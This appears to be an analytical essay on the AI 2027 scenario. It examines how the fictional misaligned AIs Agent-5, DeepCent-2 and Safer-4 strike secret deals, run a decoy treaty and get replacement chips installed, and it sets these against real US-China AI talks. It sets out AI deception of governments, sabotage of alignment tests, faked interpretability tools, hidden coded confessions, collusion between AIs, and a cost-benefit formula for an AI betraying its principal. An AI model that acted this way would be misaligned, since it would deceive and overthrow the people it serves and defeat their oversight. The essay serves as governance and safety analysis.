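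Disagreement about probabilities can solve the problem that linear values create. Suppose Agent-5 thinks some future discovery is 60 percent likely and DeepCent-2 thinks it is 30 percent likely. They could build Consensus-1 to serve only Agent-5's goals if the discovery happens and only DeepCent-2's if it does not. Agent-5 would then have an expected share of 60 percent by its own estimate, and DeepCent-2 would have 70 percent by its own. Both would prefer this to a 50–50 division, though one of them would end up with nothing.

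The bet has to be about something that the joint AI will observe. In Fearon's account of war, disagreement over who would win is what most often prevents a deal. The joint AI would never observe the answer, because the merger prevents the war. Two AIs that are each sure of victory would still have to agree on the starting weights, and Critch's rule does not help them agree.

The rule also assumes that each parent knows the other's beliefs and still keeps its own. Two superintelligences that shared all their evidence might disagree about very little, so the weights would hardly change. If one has evidence it has not shared, the other may want to bargain for it. Critch suggests that a parent might trade some of its weight for information.

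Critch and Russell warn that a contract of this sort works only if the parties still uphold it after the bets have gone against one of them. This is a reason to replace the parents altogether, since a parent that no longer exists cannot back out. They had human institutions in mind, and Critch's main motive was to make it easier for rival nations to share a powerful AI instead of racing to build their own. The public version of Consensus-1 is close to what they hoped for, but in the race ending the joint AI serves the interests of the AIs that designed it.

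### Doubts about merging, and a lottery instead

Culp accepts that the two AIs might have good reason to cooperate, and gives a 70 percent chance that DeepCent-2 has enough influence over Agent-5 for a costless contract to be worthwhile. But Culp doubts whether they could carry out a merger, because a much weaker AI may be unable to tell whether its partner is designing the successor honestly. Culp compares this to the used car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for every car, and owners of good cars stop selling. DeepCent-2 would likewise demand a larger share to make up for the risk of fraud, and Agent-5 might refuse.

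Culp's illustration of a fight between the two helps estimate how serious this is. Agent-5 has a 40 percent chance of winning, DeepCent-2 has a 10 percent chance, and there is a 50 percent chance that both are destroyed. With linear values, Agent-5 would give up as much as 60 percent of everything to avoid a fight, and DeepCent-2 would accept anything above 10 percent. If DeepCent-2 thinks it equally likely that the successor is honest or that it will get nothing, it needs a promise of more than 20 percent. Because a fight could destroy both, a deal remains possible on these odds until DeepCent-2 is about 83 percent sure of being cheated. But a dishonest Agent-5 would promise a generous share as readily as an honest one, so DeepCent-2 can't judge Agent-5's honesty from the offer.

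Culp also worries that a long design process could make the humans suspicious or let a more capable AI overtake both parties. Delay is less of a problem in 2029 than a year earlier, because by then the joint design is official policy in both countries and the AIs can work on it openly. The story also has no third AI close enough to overtake them, though Culp thinks it leaves out American competitors that would probably still matter.

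A harder problem is extracting the parents' goals. An AI's values may be too entangled with the rest of its network for anyone to separate them and put them into another system. Culp gives a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year, and possibly much more, to transfer its own values with over 99 percent accuracy. If the work grew exponentially with the size of the network, doubling the size could make it take many times as long. No one has measured this for any system like Agent-5, so the estimate is little more than a guess. Agent-4 avoided the problem by building Agent-5 to serve it, without trying to write out its own goals. Consensus-1 could likewise serve both parents, but it would then have to preserve them in some form and consult them, and the result would be closer to dividing resources than to merging values.

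Culp proposes a lottery that would avoid merging values, and credits the idea to Alek Westover. Under the contract, the two AIs would delete either DeepCent-2, with 80 percent probability, or Agent-5, with 20 percent probability, and the survivor would keep its own goals.

| Outcome | If they fight | Under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent-2 takes control | 10% | 20% |
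| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

Each AI doubles its chance of winning, so the ratio stays at four to one. Other lotteries would also leave both better off, as long as Agent-5's chance was between 40 and 90 percent. AIs with linear values lose nothing by choosing a lottery over a division, because they value an 80 percent chance of everything exactly as much as a certain 80 percent of everything. For AIs with square-root utilities, the lottery is much worse than a division. DeepCent-2 would get a utility of 0.45 from a guaranteed fifth of the resources, but an average of only 0.2 from a one-in-five chance of getting them all.

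Culp recognises that the deletion would be hard to carry out. Once the draw is over, the loser faces certain destruction, so it would do better to fight, even with only a 10 percent chance of winning. There is no stronger party to enforce the result, and any device that could reliably delete the loser might also let one side delete the other before the draw. The AIs could first hand over their resources to a jointly built successor, which would make the draw and adopt the winner's goals. But they would then have to verify that they could trust the successor, and the lottery doesn't solve that problem.

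### What solved alignment would and would not provide

Kokotajlo and colleagues respond to most of these doubts. They agree that nobody could design such a successor today, but expect it to be easy once the technical problem of aligning superintelligences is solved. They argue that a method that can align an AI to a Spec can also align it to a treaty.

The argument is strongest for an AI bound by a treaty, because a treaty, like the Spec, is already written. In the race ending, the same method has to work on the goals of two AIs, one of which serves a third AI that had not decided what it wanted. The method can give an AI a chosen goal, but it doesn't determine what that goal should be, how to weight the two AIs' goals, or how the joint AI should treat their different beliefs.

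It also matters who knows how to align a superintelligence. In the race ending, humans never work this out, but the scenario assumes that Agent-4 and Agent-5 do. DeepCent-2 needs to understand it too, or at least well enough to recognise a successor that would cheat it. Otherwise Agent-5 can build Consensus-1 to serve only Agent-5, and DeepCent-2, like the two governments, will have approved a description of an AI that it cannot check.

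## Slowdown ending, July 2028: DeepCent-2 sells out the Chinese government

Both AIs betray their governments in the race ending, but only the Chinese one does in the slowdown ending. The American AI it deals with tells the White House everything. The Chinese government has been negotiating through an adviser that works against it, and learns this only when it falls two years later.

### From a suspicion to the June summit

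By January 2028 DeepCent knows what OpenBrain discovered about Agent-4, and it suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned in the same way. OpenBrain dealt with the problem by giving up a few months of progress. DeepCent has a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power, and American cyberattacks and the precautions against them already slow its research by about a quarter. It therefore wants an alignment method that is quick to apply and reduces performance only a little.

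Hundreds of experts in both countries say they have a method for aligning AI. *AI 2027* notes that the field is so young that some expert will vouch for almost any plan, especially their own. The Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and orders DeepCent to use such a method. DeepCent has even less expertise than OpenBrain had the previous August, when about ten of OpenBrain's researchers had at least a year's experience in aligning superhuman AI. DeepCent picks a method that everyone in the room thinks is sound, and hopes its tests will catch any failure.

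By June the next model, DeepCent-2, is advising the government, and China has built it into its military. Officials did not fully trust it at first, but it is better than any human at persuasion and has produced a lot of evidence that it is trustworthy. The AIs are in effect running the talks at that month's summit, where Safer-4 advises some American delegates through earpieces and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on custom laptops.

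Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell China this and say they can prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights. China suspects a ruse and refuses, so the Americans offer tests, designed by Safer-4, that China can run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of security at those data centres, but the conversation gets no further.

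### The offer, and the coup of 2030

In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without telling Beijing. It admits it is completely misaligned and does not care about China at all. It wants to keep accumulating power, computing capacity and the kinds of information that helped it solve tasks in training. Ideally it would do research forever and gradually colonise the stars for resources. It considers the Chinese population an annoying obstacle to this, and asks what Safer-4 will give it for selling them out.

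The confession has to be deniable, or Safer-4 could ruin DeepCent-2 by forwarding it to Beijing. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that DeepCent-2 might hide it in euphemisms and veiled hints in its public writing. Safer-4 would understand them, but humans would have to rely on Safer-4's interpretation. Beijing's distrust of Safer-4, which caused the American warning to fail in June, therefore makes the offer safe in July.

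Safer-4 has a similar difficulty, because a loyal DeepCent-2 might fake a confession to find out what the Americans would accept. Safer-4 doesn't need to know whether the confession is real, since a successor that the two AIs design together will enforce the deal whatever DeepCent-2's motives are. The two AIs divide the resources of space, and DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty, which gives China nearly everything it wants.

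Around 2030, surprisingly large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The Communist Party realises that DeepCent-2 must have sold it out. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. Other countries go through similar events and join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is obviously under American control.

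The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI killing everyone than about people using AI to tear society apart. The slowdown ending combines the two dangers, since a rogue AI brings down the government by helping protesters. The result is also less democratic than the elections make it seem. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the scenario ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Chinese voters can choose a government in 2030, but whoever commands the American AIs can overrule it. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up that power.

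### How an agent comes to sell its principal

American officials had foreseen this kind of betrayal, but with the United States as the victim. In August 2027 a small group of them draws up plans for responding if an AI goes rogue. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that it will escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and destroyed the capital with mostly native armies. A year later DeepCent-2 does much the same to China, allying with the United States without leaving its data centres.

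Like the lawyers who settle a case to suit themselves, DeepCent-2 is an agent whose aims differ from its principal's. A simple model shows what turns that difference into treason. Let *b* be what the agent gains from the other side's offer, *q* the chance that its principal finds out in time to punish it, and *L* what it then loses. Let *v* be the value that the agent itself places on what its principal would lose. Betrayal pays when

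(1 − *q*)·*b* − *q*·*L* > *v*.

For DeepCent-2, *v* is close to zero because its goals concern computing power and research in space, and the survival of the Chinese state contributes to neither. It therefore doesn't need a grudge against Beijing to betray it. A human official who considers defecting usually has a family, a reputation or a conscience to think about.

The chance of discovery is small because DeepCent-2 controls most of what Beijing knows about it. It advises the leadership, guards the data centres where officials test it, and reports on its own negotiations. If *v* is zero and DeepCent-2 would lose ten times as much from discovery as it gains from the deal, betrayal is still its better option as long as the chance of discovery is below about 9 percent.

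The gain *b* depends on another party being willing to reward DeepCent-2 for betraying the Chinese government. Without a rival superpower, DeepCent-2 would be just as disloyal, but it would have to take what it wanted by force. Safer-4 can offer a reward because it represents a side that expects to control most of space and can bind itself to hand over a share.

Companies try to raise *v* by paying managers in shares, so that managers lose when the company does. Beijing could in principle do something similar. DeepCent-2 cares about space and hardly at all about Earth, while the Chinese leadership presumably cares most about staying in power in China. Beijing could keep the country and give DeepCent-2 China's whole share of space. DeepCent-2 would then give up only the few extra percent that it gets for the overthrow. But Beijing would first have to know that its AI was misaligned, and a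 government that knew this would probably rather shut the AI down. DeepCent-2 therefore cannot safely ask Beijing for a better deal, because asking would reveal its misalignment.

### Why DeepCent-2 makes its offer in July

If DeepCent-2 stayed loyal, it would be on the losing side and get whatever Beijing allowed it. Safer-3, Safer-4's predecessor, set out both a compromise and a "We win, they lose" strategy, and the US President has pursued the latter since February. Beijing might also replace DeepCent-2 with a successor whose alignment training worked.

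A coup in China might succeed, but DeepCent-2 would still face the same stronger opponent, and everyone would know that DeepCent-2 was hostile. It can already bargain with China's weapons while the government stays in place. DeepCent-2 could also try to escape. Gatlen Culp expects that weaker models in the scenario would try to copy themselves out of their data centres, and thinks a DeepCent model would be especially likely to, since it knows that it is behind. But an escaped copy would have to find computing power elsewhere, and it would leave behind the army and data centres that make DeepCent-2 worth bargaining with.

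Waiting for a better deal is DeepCent-2's worst option, because Safer-4 should be willing to concede less to avoid a war as China's chances in one shrink. In February, Safer-3 makes AI research 200 times faster than it would be with humans alone, compared with 150 times for DeepCent-1, and the slowdown that cyberattacks impose on China has risen from about 25 to 40 percent. By April, OpenBrain has Safer-4.

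DeepCent-2 could not have betrayed the Chinese government much earlier. It first had to win Beijing's trust, because an AI with no influence over the army or the data centres has little to offer. The best time to make the deal is therefore after DeepCent-2 has enough influence to hand over China, but before the American lead is so large that Safer-4 no longer needs its help.

This also explains why the weaker AI makes the first offer. Safer-4 benefits from waiting, and if it had tried to bribe an AI that turned out to be loyal, Beijing would have had proof of an American plot. Safer-4 still has good reason to accept the offer, because a slow victory could give China time to start a war. China was considering war in December 2027 and has since made vague threats that include nuclear weapons.

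### Why a true warning does not help

In June the Americans are telling the truth, and the Chinese are right not to take their word for it. Fearon's point about announcements that cost nothing applies here too. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. Washington would certainly say so if it were, but it might also say so if it weren't, because China would fall behind if it shut down its best AI or handed over the weights. Let *r* be the chance that Washington would give a false warning about an aligned model. After hearing a warning, Beijing should put the chance of misalignment at

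0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*r*).

| Chance that Washington would give a false warning | Chance of misalignment after the warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% |

If Washington would give the warning whether or not DeepCent-2 is misaligned, the warning contains no information. If Beijing also thinks that losing the race would be as bad as being betrayed, it should shut DeepCent-2 down only when the chance of misalignment is above 50 percent. The warning raises the chance above that threshold only if *r* is below about 43 percent. Washington is sabotaging Chinese data centres and wants outright victory, so an *r* that low seems unlikely.

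The test results should not reassure Beijing either. An AI that controls security at the data centres could pass the tests whether or not it was aligned, so the estimated chance of misalignment should stay at 30 percent. Beijing is wrong to give the tests more weight than the warning.

Washington could have made its warning more believable by giving something up. It could have paused its own research while China investigated, or offered Chinese inspectors access to Safer-4's weights in exchange. It could also have explained how OpenBrain caught Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers cut the shared memory that linked Agent-4's copies, isolated frozen versions from different weeks, and asked each the same questions about its research. The copies could not coordinate on the details and told contradictory lies. Chinese researchers could have run the same test on machines that DeepCent-2 had never managed,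 without trusting American software. The test might have failed, because DeepCent-2 is more capable than Agent-4 and could have prepared its copies in advance. If it had worked, Beijing would have had to shut down its best AI in the middle of the race.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also consider having White House officials repeat the warning while connected to a lie detector, since AIs might be able to build excellent ones for humans by 2028. But China would not trust a detector built by an American AI, and a Chinese AI could sabotage its own so that truthful Americans appeared to be lying. Testing the detector first might not help, because it could be rigged to fail on a single question. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts that gives correct answers in every test case, then falsely shows that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. A simple device that human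 engineers from both countries could fully understand would be more convincing, if anyone could build one that worked.

After July, American officials know far more than they did at the summit, because Safer-4 has passed DeepCent-2's confession to the White House. But they now benefit from Beijing's ignorance, and in the story they stop trying to warn the Chinese government.

Warnings about AI have already met this kind of suspicion. In September 2026, after a week of alarming statements from American AI companies, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing regarded the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had nonetheless been preparing for some of the same risks.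 Similarly, in the story, DeepCent suspects its own model months before the Americans say anything.

Some Chinese scholars have proposed ways to make such messages easier to believe. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua University essay collection on AI in the two countries, warn that governments increasingly risk mistaking an AI malfunction for a hostile act. One of the essays, by Qi Haotian of Peking University, suggests a communication channel meant only to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, contained, disguised or still spreading, leaving blame for later. Each side would quickly send a standard set of facts, including when the incident happened, which sectors it affected, any signs of disguise and what had been done to contain it.

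A channel like this could stop an accident from turning into a war. It would help less against DeepCent-2, which causes no visible incident before 2030 and would probably help write China's messages. It would be most useful if the two governments set it up early, while people still handled the reports. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

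### Why the American AI is the aligned one

Both AIs descend from Agent-2. DeepCent retrained the model's stolen weights in 2027, and OpenBrain uses the same model to build Safer-1, the first in the line that leads to Safer-4. Safer-1 is itself misaligned. The two countries diverge because the leaked memo and the committee's vote to slow down give OpenBrain a second chance.

OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They question Agent-4 and get the proof that had been missing. Because Safer-1 reasons in readable English, the researchers can see how its goals went wrong. They try many training methods before one produces the aligned Safer-2.

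Computing power makes all this possible. OpenBrain loses its lead in the slowdown, but the President uses an emergency production law to close the projects of the five next-largest American developers and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. China has no such reserve when it needs time in 2028, because the early centralisation that made it competitive in 2026 had already given DeepCent almost all of the country's AI computing power.

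An American vote to keep racing would not have reversed the roles, because both AIs are misaligned in the race ending. The roles would have fully reversed only if Beijing had slowed down, solved alignment and still ended up with more computing power. A misaligned American AI on the weaker side would then have had the same reasons to sell out Washington that DeepCent-2 had to sell out Beijing. If Beijing had solved alignment but still had less computing power, the stronger American AI would have had less need for a deal, though it might still have wanted one to avoid a war.

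The warning problem would more easily arise in reverse, with China warning the United States, and in October 2027 it partly does. After the leak, China joins European countries, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause, while Chinese and Russian propaganda bots stir up American anger about AI. The message that Agent-4 is dangerous is true, but it also serves China's interests, so an American official would have had as much reason to suspect a ruse as the Chinese do at the summit. OpenBrain eventually acts on evidence from its own researchers.

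It is hard to judge whether real Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones. jacquesthibs reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but did not call for slowing down. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This looks much like DeepCent in January 2028, but it isn't unique to China. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that most people they have spoken to at leading AI companies don't think they will need to slow down at all.

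### How Chinese readers received the scenario

Most early Chinese accounts of *AI 2027* left out the betrayal. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items, most of them from the first few days after publication in April 2025. An article on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline that omitted everything about China. A video on Bilibili covered most of the early episodes involving China but skipped the protests of 2030.

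Two small publications included more of the scenario. The blogger Liu Wei, who referred to China by a nickname, mentioned a Chinese AI that betrays its creators in secret talks with American systems, but left out the slowdown ending. A post on the site Juejin called the scenario science fiction and summarised both endings, including the American committee's deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. The post had 24 views two weeks later.

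The cuts were probably self-censorship, since the original website remained accessible in China, but the survey could not establish who made them. The cuts make it hard to know what Chinese readers thought of DeepCent-2's betrayal. The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread drew about 155,000 views. Many contributors objected that the scenario was biased against China, and some suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One contributor, Hu Yiming, questioned both its hostile framing and its assumptions about how hard alignment would be.

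None of the reported comments addresses the claim that a Chinese AI might betray Beijing for reasons that have nothing to do with China. The complaints of bias are still understandable, because in this story by American authors, China steals its rival's model, trusts the wrong AI and ends up under a government that the United States controls. Like the delegates at the June summit, a Chinese official who read the story as a warning would have to decide how much to believe a rival with something to gain.

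## The public peace treaty and the secret deal behind it

The human governments in AI 2027 have several chances to make peace and turn them all down. In both endings, they eventually sign a treaty that their AIs propose, and its public terms hide the real bargain between the AIs.

### How the human talks fail

In August 2027, before the story splits into its two endings, American diplomats consider what an arms control treaty for AI might look like. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the old nuclear treaties offer a starting point. The diplomats also ask whether both countries could halt research if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue. But the American government would rather extend its lead, and China's overtures fail.

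In the race ending, the General Secretary offers a pause in November. He fears misaligned AI, and he also fears that American AI could soon bring down his government. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he nods. Their confidence comes largely from Agent-5, which has a great deal to lose from a pause. It has just shown the Oversight Committee what it could do with more autonomy, including winning the arms race.

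In the slowdown ending, diplomats in December 2027 consider options ranging from war to a pause. They discuss a joint research project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN or on Intelsat, which ran shared communications satellites, and an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement, but neither government trusts the other enough to sign one. The US government tightens its export controls and requires all chips to have tamper-resistant features such as location tracking.

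In February 2028, Safer-3 revives the idea of a deal with China as one of three strategies it sets out for the President. A deal would give each side most of what it wants and avoid the risk of war. It would also allow more time, which Safer-3 has reason to want because it is not certain that humans could keep control of its successors. The President chooses "We win, they lose" instead, a slogan borrowed from the investor Marc Andreessen. He thinks that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably settle before the war turns nuclear. The story treats the Safer models as aligned by then, so his refusal cannot be blamed on a misaligned adviser.

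### Why the AIs' treaty gets signed

Five months later, the same President accepts a treaty with China. The engineers' assurances had not been enough in December, but in July each government hears from an AI it relies on that verification will work. The two AIs have worked out terms that offer both countries practically everything they want, so neither has to give in. The public, uneasy about the speed of change, also wants a deal.

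Human negotiators could not have offered such terms honestly, since they would have had to divide power on Earth between the two sides. The AIs avoid this problem because DeepCent-2 wants space rather than Earth. The treaty can be generous to Beijing because the secret deal allows the Americans to replace the Chinese government.

Washington also doesn't have to abandon its aim of "We win, they lose". The compromise that Safer-3 described in February would have required the United States to give something up, perhaps by slowing its buildup or having fewer weapons. The July treaty leads to an American victory without a war.

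The race ending needs a different explanation because both governments are deceived in it. In 2027 the Americans refused to stop because they thought they were winning. By 2029 both countries are full of new weapons that their AIs urged them to build, and victory no longer looks easy. The AIs, which helped create this danger, then propose a treaty to end it. Officials have also grown used to accepting almost everything Agent-5 recommends. The 2029 treaty puts the AIs' own successor in charge, whereas a pause in 2027 would have constrained them. Governments that depend on AIs for advice about treaties are likely to end up with treaties that suit the AIs.

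### Who knows what

| | Race ending, 2029 | Slowdown ending, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI | Knows the real deal | Knows the real deal |
| DeepCent-2 | Knows the real deal | Knows the real deal |
| White House | Believes Consensus-1 will help both countries and everyone else flourish | Knows the real deal, because Safer-4 reports the whole discussion |
| Chinese government | Believes the same as the White House | Knows only the decoy treaty |
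| American and Chinese publics | Believe the same as their governments | Know only the decoy treaty |

The American secret in the slowdown ending may be less safe than the table suggests. Since November 2027, every member of the Oversight Committee has been able to read the logs of all interactions with OpenBrain's models. The committee has between five and ten technology executives and as many officials, and their staff can read the logs too. If this access covers Safer-4's conversation with DeepCent-2, dozens of people could find out that the treaty is a decoy.

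One of them could tell Beijing. Chinese leaders dismissed a true American warning at the June summit, and they might dismiss a leak as a trick too. But a leaker who risked prison would be more believable than a diplomat because, as Fearon argues about costly signals, someone who was bluffing would be less willing to take that risk. An earlier whistleblower, in October 2027, changed American policy in one of the two endings.

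The deception also affects an American election. The Vice President trails badly in March 2028, but by September he leads by five points, helped by what voters see as a grand bargain for lasting peace. When people at town halls ask who controls the AIs, he mentions a committee of experts without giving details. Voters cannot tell that the bargain includes terms for overthrowing the Chinese government.

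### One enforcement mechanism for two treaties

In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1's first duty is to enforce its designers' treaty, and no later order or retraining is supposed to override that duty. Both countries then install chips that can run only Consensus-1. This arrangement would work the same way whatever the treaty said, so Consensus-1 could enforce a division of space or the removal of one country's government as well as it could enforce peace.

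Inspectors check that each country has replaced its old chips with the new ones. This reassures Beijing that Washington is not secretly keeping its old AI, which matters if Beijing fears a surprise attack, but it doesn't show what the new AI is for. The inspections would go equally well whether or not the treaty has a secret part, so if Beijing starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance of one, it should still put the chance at 10 percent after a hundred perfect inspections.

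Careful inspection even worsens Beijing's position, because each new chip Beijing verifies helps enforce the secret terms as well as the public ones.

For the decoy to work, Consensus-1 must also behave as people would expect from the public treaty until resistance is hopeless, which takes about two years in the slowdown ending. The public and secret terms need not conflict openly for most of that time. For example, a promise that neither country will attack the other does not oblige an AI to help Beijing put down protests.

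### The secret protocol of 1939

Governments have hidden one agreement behind another before. On 23 August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union publicly promised not to attack each other for ten years. In a secret protocol, they divided Poland, Finland, the Baltic states and part of Romania into spheres of influence. As in *AI 2027*, the public treaty was useful in itself, because it spared Germany an immediate war on two fronts, and the people whose future the protocol decided had no part in the talks.

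Hitler and Stalin both knew about the secret protocol to their 1939 pact, and its victims were other countries. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the victim is one of the treaty's two signatories, China, which is betrayed by the AI that negotiated for it. In the race ending, both the United States and China are betrayed by their own AIs.

The protocol was also hard to keep secret and impossible to enforce. Hans von Herwarth, a German diplomat in Moscow, told an American colleague about it within a day. Germany invaded Poland the following week and the Soviet Union did so on 17 September, which made the division obvious, although Moscow denied until 1989 that the protocol existed. Germany broke the pact in June 1941 by invading the Soviet Union. DeepCent-2 has no staff who might leak its secrets out of conscience, and Consensus-1 is meant to make such a betrayal impossible.

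### How a government could notice

To discover the deception in time, Beijing would have needed its own people to read the instructions Consensus-1 follows. By the spring of 2028, even OpenBrain's technical staff are watching their AIs work and being slowly tutored on the results, and DeepCent has less expertise. Beijing could have made the job easier by refusing, before it signed, any design that contained a document other than the public treaty or a part its experts could not explain. If Consensus-1 exists to enforce the public treaty, it should need no other. These conditions would probably have ruled out every design the AIs were willing to offer, but their refusal to offer a simpler one would have been a reason for suspicion.

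Beijing would also have needed advice from someone other than DeepCent-2, and another copy of the same AI would not have helped. In the race ending, the American government runs separate copies of Agent-5 on extra-secure machines and trains them to keep secrets, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for them to pass anything useful to the rest. An official who asked one of these copies for a second opinion would get the same opinion. Officials who refuse to use Agent-5 fall behind colleagues who rely on it, so a government could not rely on individual officials to stay independent. It would have to keep a separate group of people, with older models on separate machines, and accept slower advice. Both countries make this harder by each concentrating their AI research in one company, which leaves no strong rival model to consult.

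Finally, Beijing could have tested how Consensus-1 behaved in situations the public treaty did not cover. It might have simulated mass protests in Chinese cities and watched whether the AI carried out the government's orders. Or the two governments could have jointly told it to amend the treaty. A refusal would suggest that it served a bargain between their AIs rather than the governments themselves. The designers could excuse a refusal by saying that Consensus-1 must ignore later orders to prevent either country from cheating. Beijing should therefore have insisted in advance that the two countries could change the terms together.

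A superintelligence might recognise these tests and pass them anyway, so a pass would be much weaker evidence than a failure. Beijing would also have had to act quickly, because by October 2028 the new chips already make up a significant minority of the total.

### American and Chinese talks on AI in 2026

In the real world, talks on AI between the two governments are still at an early stage. Sun Chenghao summarizes them in the English edition of the Tsinghua essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments.

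The American side has made much the same argument as OpenBrain's leaders. According to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese news report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. In September Bessent ruled out a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the race ending, Washington refuses to pause even though China offers to.

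Bessent spoke shortly before the two sides were due to hold their first round of talks. In July OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the governments to use the September meeting to discuss losing control of AI. It proposed an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, open publication of alignment research and a joint statement by the two presidents. The definition was meant to meet Chinese state television's condition that real dangers be separated from ordinary competition. The broadcaster also wanted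 the United States to show that any rules would bind its own companies.

China's commerce ministry confirmed that the meeting took place as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the subject "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term, while *Urgent* (2026), an announcement from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence. Bessent said in November that the two sides would also share methods of testing models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue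 includes no commitment to slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global rules that might hold the technology back. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on one rule, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions again that week, and that the presidents were due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

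Requiring humans to take part in military decisions could prevent an accidental war, but it would not prevent either bargain in *AI 2027*, because human leaders approve both treaties and order the replacement of the chips. The leaders make these mistakes because of what their AIs have told them.

Critics of any AI treaty worry more about the other government. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants a treaty because it is behind and intends to cheat. It says American courts would hold American companies to the terms, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. It compares this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. It also argues that inspection is hopeless, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing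 campaign with no visible change in what a country owns. It favors denying China chips and moving as fast as possible.

The decoy treaty is possible because it is difficult to see what a model is for. In the slowdown ending, China replaces its chips as promised, while the White House acts in bad faith. American law does not restrain the White House, because the public does not know about the secret terms. Dodge and Hochberg allow for a danger closer to the one in the story when they write that any arms control framework should treat AI models as possible agents in their own right.

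The Center for American Progress argues that distrust need not prevent cooperation, because each side only has to see that avoiding a loss of control is in its own interest. It says that better alignment methods give no country a lasting advantage, so both should publish them, and that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not. The slowdown ending is a counterexample, because the United States wins there by having an aligned AI when China does not. If OpenBrain had published the training method behind Safer-2 in January 2028, and DeepCent had accepted the delay needed to use it, Beijing might have had a loyal AI by July. That would have made an honest treaty easier to reach, but a President committed to "We win, they lose" would have had a strong reason to keep the method secret.

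## Enforcing the deal by replacing the chips

The two AIs rely on replacing both countries' chips to ensure that either side would lose by breaking their deal. The plan requires a chip that nobody can reprogram and a way to deal with the chips each side hides, but it doesn't depend on a court or goodwill.

### From the factory to the data centre

AI 2027 describes the process most fully in the slowdown ending. In August 2028 the factories start switching to chips designed for Consensus-1. The new chips are tamper-evident, so anyone who interferes with one leaves traces an inspector can see. The two countries upgrade their data centres in stages and at the same pace, so that they finish at about the same time. They can start with the most important chips. That way, either country would lose a lot by breaking the deal even early in the process.

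The deal can be enforced without finding every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against the AI running its own infrastructure. Consensus-1 also has a duty to hunt down data centres that still run the old AIs, including any that its own country has hidden.

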